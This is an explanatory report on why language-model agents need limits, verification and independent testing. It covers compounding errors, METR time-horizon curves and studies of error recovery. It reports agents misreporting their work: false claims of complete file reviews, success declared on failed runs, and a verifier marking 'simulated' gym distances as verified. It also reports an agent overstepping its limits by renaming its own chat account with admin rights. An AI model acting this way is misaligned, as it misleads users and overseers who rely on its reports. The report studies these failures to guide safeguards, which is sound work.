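# Limited autonomy, verification and independent testing for agents built on language models

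## What language-model agents are and why their mistakes matter

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. Businesses use agents to write program code, deal with customers, fill in web forms and work through documents. An agent works through a task in many small steps, often unsupervised, and any step can go wrong. Engineers and safety researchers have proposed three kinds of safeguard: limits on what an agent may do alone, checks on its work as it goes, and tests by outsiders before anyone relies on it. The case for these safeguards rests on a few premises about error and doesn't assume that the agent has bad aims.

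### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness assembles what the model reads, turns its reply into an action, runs the action and feeds the result back to the model. The actions available to the agent are its tools. One round of the loop is a step, and all the steps in one attempt at a task make up a run.

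Take a shop that lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness gives the model this message, the shop's instructions and four tools, which look up orders, open the refund policy, pay money back and send email. A good run might go like this:

1. The model asks for the customer's orders. The harness runs the search and returns two kettles, one bought in March and one in October.
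2. The model picks the October order and asks for the refund policy, which the harness returns.
3. The model judges that the policy covers breakage and calls the payment tool for £40. The tool returns a confirmation.
4. The model emails the customer and reports that the refund is complete. The run ends.

A mistake is possible at every line. The model can pick the March order, misread the policy, or report a refund that the payment tool rejected. The tool can also time out after sending the money, so that the model sees no confirmation and tries again. Ordinary payment software prevents double payment by attaching a key to each request so that the receiving computer can recognise a repeat. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain that an agent can accidentally defeat this guard because the model writes the request afresh each time, so the second version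 may differ from the first and may not match the old key.

Wang and colleagues looked for the first error in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In 40 runs it was a bad decision that the agent made on adequate information, in 25 a fabricated fact or result, and in 10 an observation that the agent misread or dropped. A language model labeled the errors and no human has yet checked a sample, so the split between kinds is rough. Failures can also start outside the model. A plain text search of the logs from one system showed that in 26 of 58 failed runs the provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

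Good design removes some of these openings. In *building effective agents*, Willison quotes advice from the AI developer Anthropic that an agent should judge its progress at each step by results from its environment, such as a tool's output. Anthropic also advises builders to add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Agents of late 2026 can carry such runs much further than the agents of 2023 could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model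 capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Models still lag in judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Everyday work also seems harder than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times the observed ones.

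### Faults, errors, failures and risk

People use "mistake" for several things that engineers distinguish. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined these in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

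Suppose the refund agent picks the March order. That choice is the fault. The error is the wrong order number in the text the model reads at every later step. The failure occurs when the shop refunds the wrong order. The definition also allows us to place the fault earlier, in a search tool that returned two kettles without marking the recent one.

Many errors never become failures. The agent may reread the message and correct the order number, or the policy may rule out a refund on other grounds so that the number no longer matters. When an error does lead to a failure, some time usually passes first, and a check is an attempt to catch the error during that time.

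Not all failures matter equally, so engineers also need a measure of risk. The usual one multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity and adds up the products over everything that might go wrong:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Suppose an agent refunds £40 in error in one run in 100, and in one run in 10,000 puts the order number into the amount field and pays out £50,000. The first error costs an average of 40p per run and the second £5, for a total of £5.40. Halving both error rates would cut the total to £2.70. A rule in the harness that blocks any refund above £200 would cut it to 42p at most, without making the agent more accurate.

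The formula requires probabilities that nobody knows for a new agent. It also works only if all harms can be measured on one scale. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or cannot be compared with it. Engineers therefore usually rank failures by severity and set a maximum acceptable probability for each level, which prevents many small savings from offsetting one disaster.

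### Wrong answers and wrong actions

A chatbot that misstates a refund policy can harm people who believe it, but a person still decides whether to act on what it says. With an agent, the harness carries out what the model writes, so if the agent refunds the wrong order, the money has left by the time anyone reads about it. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the same concern that people have fewer opportunities to step in when an agent fails.

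Wang and colleagues describe a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and took 98 actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have corrected the account name, nor would it recover a production database that an agent had deleted, which would be a far more serious loss.

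### The argument in five premises

The argument for the safeguards runs as follows.

1. Every step has some chance of error, and nobody can know that chance in advance.
2. Errors accumulate over a run unless something catches and repairs them.
3. Some effects of an agent's actions are permanent.
4. The agent's own report of success is weak evidence of success.
5. The developer's own tests are not enough to show that an agent is fit for a given use.

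The first premise is true of human clerks as well, which is why shops have spending limits and second signatures. But an agent's error rate is harder to determine. Reid and colleagues write that agents can fabricate answers, lose track of the task, react to small changes in wording and misstate their confidence, and that researchers still struggle to characterise these weaknesses. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. If an agent handled one hard complaint well, the shop would therefore have little basis for predicting how it would handle the next.

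Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "unless". In the simplest model, the chance of a run without errors is the product of the chances of getting each step right, so it shrinks as runs grow longer. But an agent that finishes week-long tasks must either make very few errors or repair many of them, and how far the premise applies depends on which it does.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone (premise 3). Agents differ in how many of their tools have irreversible effects. Looking up an order has none, and a payment may or may not be reversible. Wang and colleagues add that agent software often keeps no record of which effects it has already caused, so even reversible ones can be hard to find.

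Researchers have measured the fourth premise extensively in 2026. An agent's report of success is evidence to the extent that the agent makes it more often after succeeding than after failing. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* describes a test of web agents that closely resembles the refund case.

In this 2026 work, researchers tampered with the websites the agents had to use. Four of the six text-based agents declared the task complete at the end of 99–100% of the altered runs, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Because these agents declared completion almost every time, their declarations were of little use in telling success from failure. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an Amazon purchase. It submitted the return, received a success message forged by the researchers, and stopped at the fifth step without checking the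 order's status.

An agent's report can be misleading even when nobody has forged anything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the user, usually by claiming a complete review and otherwise by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

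An agent can also describe its work accurately but be wrong that the task is finished. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the code never reached the change request that the user cared about.

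Some agents report their own success more accurately. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control a robot and then judge whether they had completed the task. GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 54 of its 55 successful attempts and on 3 of its 20 failures, so 54 of its 57 claims were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in two different set-ups, claimed success on 13 of 38 failures and 11 of 41, and about 73% of its claims were correct. Premise 4 therefore holds more strongly for some agents than for others, and a shop would have to test its own agent on its own refunds to learn how often the agent is right when it reports that a refund is done.

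Premise 5 combines two complaints. The first is that any set of tests, whoever runs it, samples only a few of the situations an agent will meet. The second is that the developer chooses the tests and earns money if they go well. Only the second calls for an outsider, and an outsider's findings may be only partly published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

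The argument for limits depends mainly on premises 1 and 3. If a step can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw and its effect is permanent, checking it afterwards is too late, so the shop has to keep the action small or not let the agent take it. Most of this argument depends on premise 3, because if payments were reversible, the shop could let the agent pay freely and reverse the bad payments on Friday. Premise 2 adds a reason to limit the length of a run.

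The need for verification follows from premises 2 and 4. Errors that build on one another are easiest to repair early, and the agent's word is not dependable, so the shop does better to check another source, such as the payment ledger. The need for independent testing follows from premises 1 and 5. Before deciding how much to delegate, the shop needs an estimate of the error rate from someone who does not profit from a low one.

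The premises don't settle how strict these measures should be, because they don't cover the drawbacks of delay. Wang and colleagues note that stopping an agent can preserve safety but also keep it from finishing its task. A refund agent that asks permission for everything saves the shop no work.

### Mistakes and bad aims

Avižienis and colleagues divide the faults that people introduce into malicious and nonmalicious ones. Nonmalicious faults include unnoticed slips, deliberate decisions that turned out badly, and incompetence. The five premises require only nonmalicious faults. Renaming an account to "Alex Turner" was a bad decision, but nothing in the record suggests malice. Smyth and colleagues also define overclaiming without reference to intent, as a final report that contradicts the agent's own record of what it did.

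The boundary is not perfectly clear. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, can make models more sensitive to what they expect a grader to reward. An agent trained this way could regularly overstate its success without any intent to work against its user. Its false reports would then err toward claiming success, which strengthens premise 4 but still requires no hidden goal.

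An argument about deliberate misbehaviour would also have to show that the agent has an aim that conflicts with its user's, can tell where the checks are weak, and acts on this knowledge. Such misbehaviour would be harder to guard against. A £200 cap on each refund works well when an agent mistakenly enters an order number as the amount, but an agent that meant to empty the account could issue a thousand refunds of £199.

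## How small error rates add up over many steps

According to premise 2, errors accumulate over a run unless something catches and repairs them. The simplest way to put a number on this is to multiply. Suppose a run has $N$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes two steps without error 98% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of its 100-step runs without error, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong. When errors are rare, the chance of an error-free run depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors in the run. An agent that makes one error per 100 steps is about as likely to complete 100 steps without error as an agent that makes one error per 1,000 steps is to complete 1,000.

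The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never recovers. Real agents break all three assumptions. The refund agent is more likely to make a mistake when choosing between two kettle orders than when sending an email. If it picks the wrong order, its later steps will probably be wrong too, unless it notices the mistake.

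### LeCun's argument against long answers

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, used the formula in lectures in 2023 to argue against language models themselves. A language model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. LeCun let $e$ stand for the chance that the next token takes the text outside the set of acceptable answers. An answer of $n$ tokens then stays acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay acceptable 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a redesign would fix the problem.

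The usual reply is that a wrong token need not be final. A model can write down a wrong intermediate result and correct it two lines later, and an agent can run its code, read the error message and rewrite the faulty part. Let $\varepsilon$ be the per-step error rate and $r$ the share of errors that the agent repairs in time. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\bigr)^N$$

With an error rate of 1% and nine errors in ten repaired, a 100-step run succeeds 90% of the time.

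Under this reply, success declines more slowly but still exponentially with the number of steps, as long as a constant fraction of errors goes uncorrected. LeCun's argument gives no lower limit on $\varepsilon(1-r)$, so the collapse could come after ten steps or after ten million. Agents that finish week-long tasks show that any such limit must be low. If such a task takes 2,000 steps, an agent that completes it half the time can make no more than about one uncorrected error per 2,900 steps.

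### Errors that come in clusters

The effect of correlation between steps is easy to get backwards. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so wrong steps cluster. They argue that this raises the variance of results, and expect performance to fall more than proportionally as tasks get longer.

At a fixed per-step error rate, a flawless run is more likely when errors cluster in a few runs than when they occur independently. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an agent gets all 100 steps right in 37% of runs. In an extreme case of clustering, the agent misunderstands its instructions in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other 99. The per-step error rate is still 1%, yet 99% of runs are flawless. Both cases average one wrong step per run, but the independent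 errors are spread over 63% of runs and the clustered errors over only 1%.

Milder clustering has the same effect. Suppose a step that follows a wrong step is wrong half the time. If the overall error rate stays at 1%, the error rate after a correct step must be about 0.5%, which raises the chance of a flawless 100-step run to about 60%.

The argument fails even when variance is considered. In the extreme case, the variance of the number of wrong steps rises from about 1 to 99. But what matters is whether the whole run succeeds, and the variance of that outcome falls from 0.23 to 0.01 because nearly every run succeeds.

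Clustering of errors is harmful when the error rate rises sharply after a mistake but stays the same after a correct step. A flawless run is then as likely as before, but a run with one mistake soon contains many, and an agent that could have fixed one mistake has to fix several. The harm comes from the increase in the overall error rate.

The measurements in *Beyond pass@1* are more useful than its theory. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks, which they sorted into four classes by how long a person would need to complete them, from under five minutes to over two hours. They gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

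These results don't isolate the effect of correlation, because the longer software tasks are also harder. The short ones include fixing a single function, and the longest include moving a whole program from an old version of Python to a new one. The flat result for documents shows that a task can take a person much longer without being much harder for an agent. Khanal and colleagues note that human time and the number of tool calls can diverge substantially between fields.

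Khanal and colleagues found direct signs of clustering. They treated a sudden rise in disorder among an agent's last five tool calls as the start of a "meltdown", in which the agent repeats itself, contradicts what it has seen or makes up results. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, at up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to the more ambitious plans those models pursue.

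### How METR measures task length

Steps are hard to compare across agents, since one agent may do with a single command what another does with twenty. The time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

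Each agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate, with task length on a logarithmic scale, and reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve.

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The refund agent likewise does many short, separate tasks. Its time horizon may therefore look more than adequate, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of refunds. If each refund independently has a 99.9% chance of going right, the chance that 1,000 refunds all go right is again 37%.

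A shop would care about an agent's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, but METR does not report this. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since a perfect agent would score 99% if a design mistake made one task in 100 impossible. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but that does not provide a starting value. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires assuming how the success rate changes with task length and extrapolating.

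### A constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. On his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. This is $p^N$ with very small steps. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

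$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Horizons at other success rates follow from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon one seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

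Ord judged that this curve, which has one adjustable parameter instead of two, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of those. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the difference might arise because the human curve averages over people of different ability.

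### A falling hazard rate

An analysis by Gus Hamilton changed Ord's mind about the agents too. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has a second adjustable number, $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is Ord's original curve. The hazard rate rises over time if $k$ is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if $k$ is below 1. Ord gave little weight to the better fit alone, because an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat. He was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The agents' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

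This is good news for long tasks and bad news for short ones. If the 50% horizon stays put and $k$ falls, more of the risk lies near the start. The 99% horizon is

$$T_{99} = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

For the agent that completes ten-hour tasks 50% of the time, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.6 reduces the length of task it can complete 99% of the time from nine minutes to about half a minute.

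METR's published figures for GPT-5 allow a rough test of whether the hazard rate is constant. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, while a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ would put it at 21 minutes, which is much closer to the published figure. But METR takes both horizons from its own fitted curve, so the test partly compares one curve with another.

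There is nothing comparable to test estimates against at a 99% success rate. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The size of the gap depends on the AI model and how the curves are fitted. If both curves are made to pass through GPT-5's two published horizons, the 99% horizon is 14 seconds on the Weibull curve and 29 seconds on METR's.

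The human figures are a reason not to take the Weibull curve literally for very short tasks. With $k=0.37$ and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the curve gives people a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second, which is too short to read the instructions. Either the curve has the wrong shape for such tasks, or the human failures in METR's data have causes, such as giving up, that would not arise in brief, simple tasks.

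Estimates for single models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so Ord expected its $k$ to be close to the human value. The estimate was instead similar to those for the other agents, and he could not explain why.

### Hard tasks and hard subtasks

Another reason long tasks may fail more often is that they are more likely to contain something hard. Jacob Hilton develops this idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. The Bradley–Terry model rates players so that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their scores. Hilton treats a task and an agent as two players.

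Give the task $n_T$ random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and give the agent $n_M$ random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since each of the $n_T + n_M$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}$$

If $n_T$ grows in proportion to human time, this is exactly METR's type of curve with its steepness fixed at 1. Hilton checked the steepness METR had found for 14 models, which ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most values were a little below 1, which is what errors in the measured task lengths would produce. People were again the exception, with a value of 0.56.

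For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curves compare as follows.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 13 min | 9 min | 0.1% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ (agents) | 1 h 31 min | 31 s | 6% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.37$ (people) | 28 min | 0.4 s | 20% |
| Hilton's difficulty rating | 2 h 30 min | 6 min | 9% |

The choice of curve affects which safeguards make sense. If every minute adds the same risk, limiting the length of runs limits the risk. If one hard subtask decides the outcome, cutting a job into short pieces achieves little, because one piece will still contain the hard part. The shop would then do better to identify the difficult cases and pass them to a person.

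In a reply to Hilton, Ord objected that an agent has to get through every subtask, not just the hardest, and that each has its own chance of success, so the natural model is a product of unequal probabilities. Hilton accepts that agents can fail at easier subtasks, but notes that the constant-hazard model has the opposite defect of ignoring recovery from small errors. Hilton thinks an ideal model would account for both more subtasks and harder ones, but that the data are too noisy to fit it.

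Differences between whole tasks matter too. Near its time horizon, GPT-5 completed about a third of tasks on every run and failed another third on every run. If it had an even chance on every run, only about 3% of tasks would have ended in six successes or six failures. Repeated attempts at customer-service tasks show the same pattern. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed all eight attempts at a task only 25% of the time. They rightly present this as a sign of unreliability, but if the attempts had been independent, all eight would have succeeded only 2% of the time, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and failed almost every time on others.

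A mixture like this can produce a falling hazard rate by itself. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The hazard rate is constant for each kind, and the average over both is about 35% per hour at the start. By the tenth hour, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the tasks still in progress are easy, and the average has dropped to 0.8% per hour. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

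So a $k$ of 0.6 doesn't show that agents become more dependable as a run goes on. METR recorded whether agents finished tasks of various lengths, not when a run went wrong, so its data couldn't easily show this. An agent that is still working after ten hours may likewise have made a fatal mistake in the second hour without noticing, so the fact that it is still working shouldn't reassure a manager.

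Other evidence suggests that an hour of human work is a poor unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours. By contrast, under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeded on 98% of 3-minute tasks would succeed on only 82% of 30-minute tasks.

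The differences between fields are larger still. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models are poor at reading screens. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Results also vary within a single company. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running the company's models.

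### What rising time horizons change

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put OpenAI's o3, then among the best models, at around 110 minutes. By early 2026 the leading models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite contained few tasks that long, and for many of them METR had only guessed how long a human would take. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

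The current figures of about a work week and a doubling every 3.6 months come from the November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from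 one another. The horizons also rose by 28–47% when the analysis included failed human attempts.

Faisal reports that the 80% horizons on everyday work behind Naam's comparison were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from 16 minutes would give a 99% horizon of 43 seconds under a constant hazard rate and between five and six seconds with $k=0.6$.

Progress so far seems to have stretched the whole curve without changing its shape. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a longer version of the first essay, Ord shows that if the hazard rate falls by some factor throughout a task, the horizon at every success rate grows by the same factor. In METR's early data, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. Hamilton's results are consistent with this, since $k$ barely changed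 as models improved.

As the time horizon grows, agents fail less often on tasks of a fixed length, by an amount that depends on $k$. Under a constant hazard rate ($k=1$), the failure rate on a short task falls tenfold when the horizon grows tenfold, which takes about a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. With $k=0.6$, the same reduction would require the horizon to grow 46-fold, which would take about 20 months.

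If agents are given longer tasks as their horizon grows, their failure rate stays the same. An agent with a 100-hour horizon fails half of its 100-hour tasks, just as its predecessor with a ten-hour horizon failed half of its ten-hour tasks. A shop that used its agent only for refunds on cracked kettles could expect fewer wrong refunds from each new model. If the shop also handed over its supplier disputes and yearly accounts as soon as an agent could finish them half the time, half of those jobs would still go wrong, and someone would have to search many more hours of work to find each mistake.

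## Whether agents notice and recover from their mistakes

The formulas for long runs either treat every error as fatal or assume that the agent repairs a fixed share of its errors. They leave out the period between an error and a failure, when the agent can still recover. A model with three states includes this period.

### A model with three states

A run is clean as long as nothing the agent relies on is wrong. It becomes contaminated when the agent relies on an error it could still repair, and it has irreversibly failed once the error has an effect that nobody can undo. When the refund agent picks the March order, its run becomes contaminated. If it rereads the customer's message and corrects its choice before paying, the run is clean again. If it pays first and the money can't be recovered, the run has irreversibly failed.

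Suppose an error enters at each clean step with probability $q$. At each contaminated step, the agent repairs the error with probability $r$, and the error becomes irreversible with probability $b$. Otherwise the run stays contaminated. An error then ends in failure with probability $b/(b+r)$, so the failure rate per clean step is

$$h = q\,\frac{b}{b+r}$$

Here $r$ is the chance of repair at each step. The share of errors that the agent eventually repairs is $r/(b+r)$.

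Let $q = 0.02$, so that the agent makes an error at one clean step in 50, and let $b = 0.05$. If the repair rate $r$ is also 0.05, half of all errors end in failure, the failure rate is 1% per clean step, and 37% of runs survive 100 clean steps. If $r$ rises to 0.45, only one error in ten ends in failure and 82% of runs survive, even though the agent makes errors at the same rate. With $r$ still at 0.05, the agent would have to make a fifth as many errors to do as well.

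Only the ratio of $b$ to $r$ matters, so cutting the rate at which errors become permanent to a ninth helps exactly as much as making repairs nine times more likely. A shop could do the first by holding each payment for a day, or the second by helping the agent notice wrong orders sooner.

The agent itself also cannot repair errors after a run ends, for example if it declares a refund complete while the run is contaminated.

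### How often agents recover

The largest study of recovery so far, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. The first two agreed well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

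The annotators found a first mistake in about 1,120 runs. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong.

The recovery rate depends heavily on the kind of work. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software repair tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. The overall rate is low largely because 829 of the flawed runs were terminal tasks and only 259 were software repair tasks. With equal numbers of each, it would have been around 45%.

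In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted how many individual errors agents repaired, rather than how many tasks they completed. Two language models marked errors in 1,259 agent runs on desktop programs and websites, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without help.

| Kind of work | What counts as recovery | Share | Source |
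|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Solving the task after a first mistake | 72% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Terminal tasks | Solving the task after a first mistake | 19% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Desktop programs | Repairing a single error | 55% | Duan and colleagues |
| Websites | Repairing a single error | 33% | Duan and colleagues |

Repairing an error is easier than finishing the task. Agents that repaired all their errors completed 60% of their tasks. Those that repaired only some completed 18%, no better than the 21% for agents that repaired none, so one remaining error seems to be enough to make a task fail.

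Newer models repair more of their errors. On desktop tasks where every model made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

Agents usually repair errors quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, but one repair took 78 steps. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, a median of two steps would make a wait of 78 practically impossible. Some errors must be much harder to repair than others, and $r$ is an average over all of them. An error that has lasted a while is therefore less likely to be repaired at the next step than a new one. A supervisor who wants to avoid needless interruptions could wait a few steps before stepping in, provided the agent can't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

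### Why noticing is not enough

Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered from their mistakes about as often whether or not they noticed them. Among software runs in which the agent's reasoning was visible, 76% recovered in both cases. In terminal tasks, 18% recovered when the agent had noticed and 16% when it had not. Combining both kinds of work would make noticing look harmful, because terminal agents notice more of their mistakes and recover from fewer. Language models judged whether an agent had noticed, and Rahman and colleagues describe their results on recovery and noticing as directional.

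An agent can recover without noticing its mistake, because a failing test may prompt it to rewrite the code even if it never works out what it had misunderstood. In Duan and colleagues' data, 172 of the 725 repaired errors had no identifiable moment at which the agent recognised the problem.

Conversely, an agent can have evidence of an error and not act on it. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents back to the original errors. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared after another 67% of the run's length. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were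 "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.
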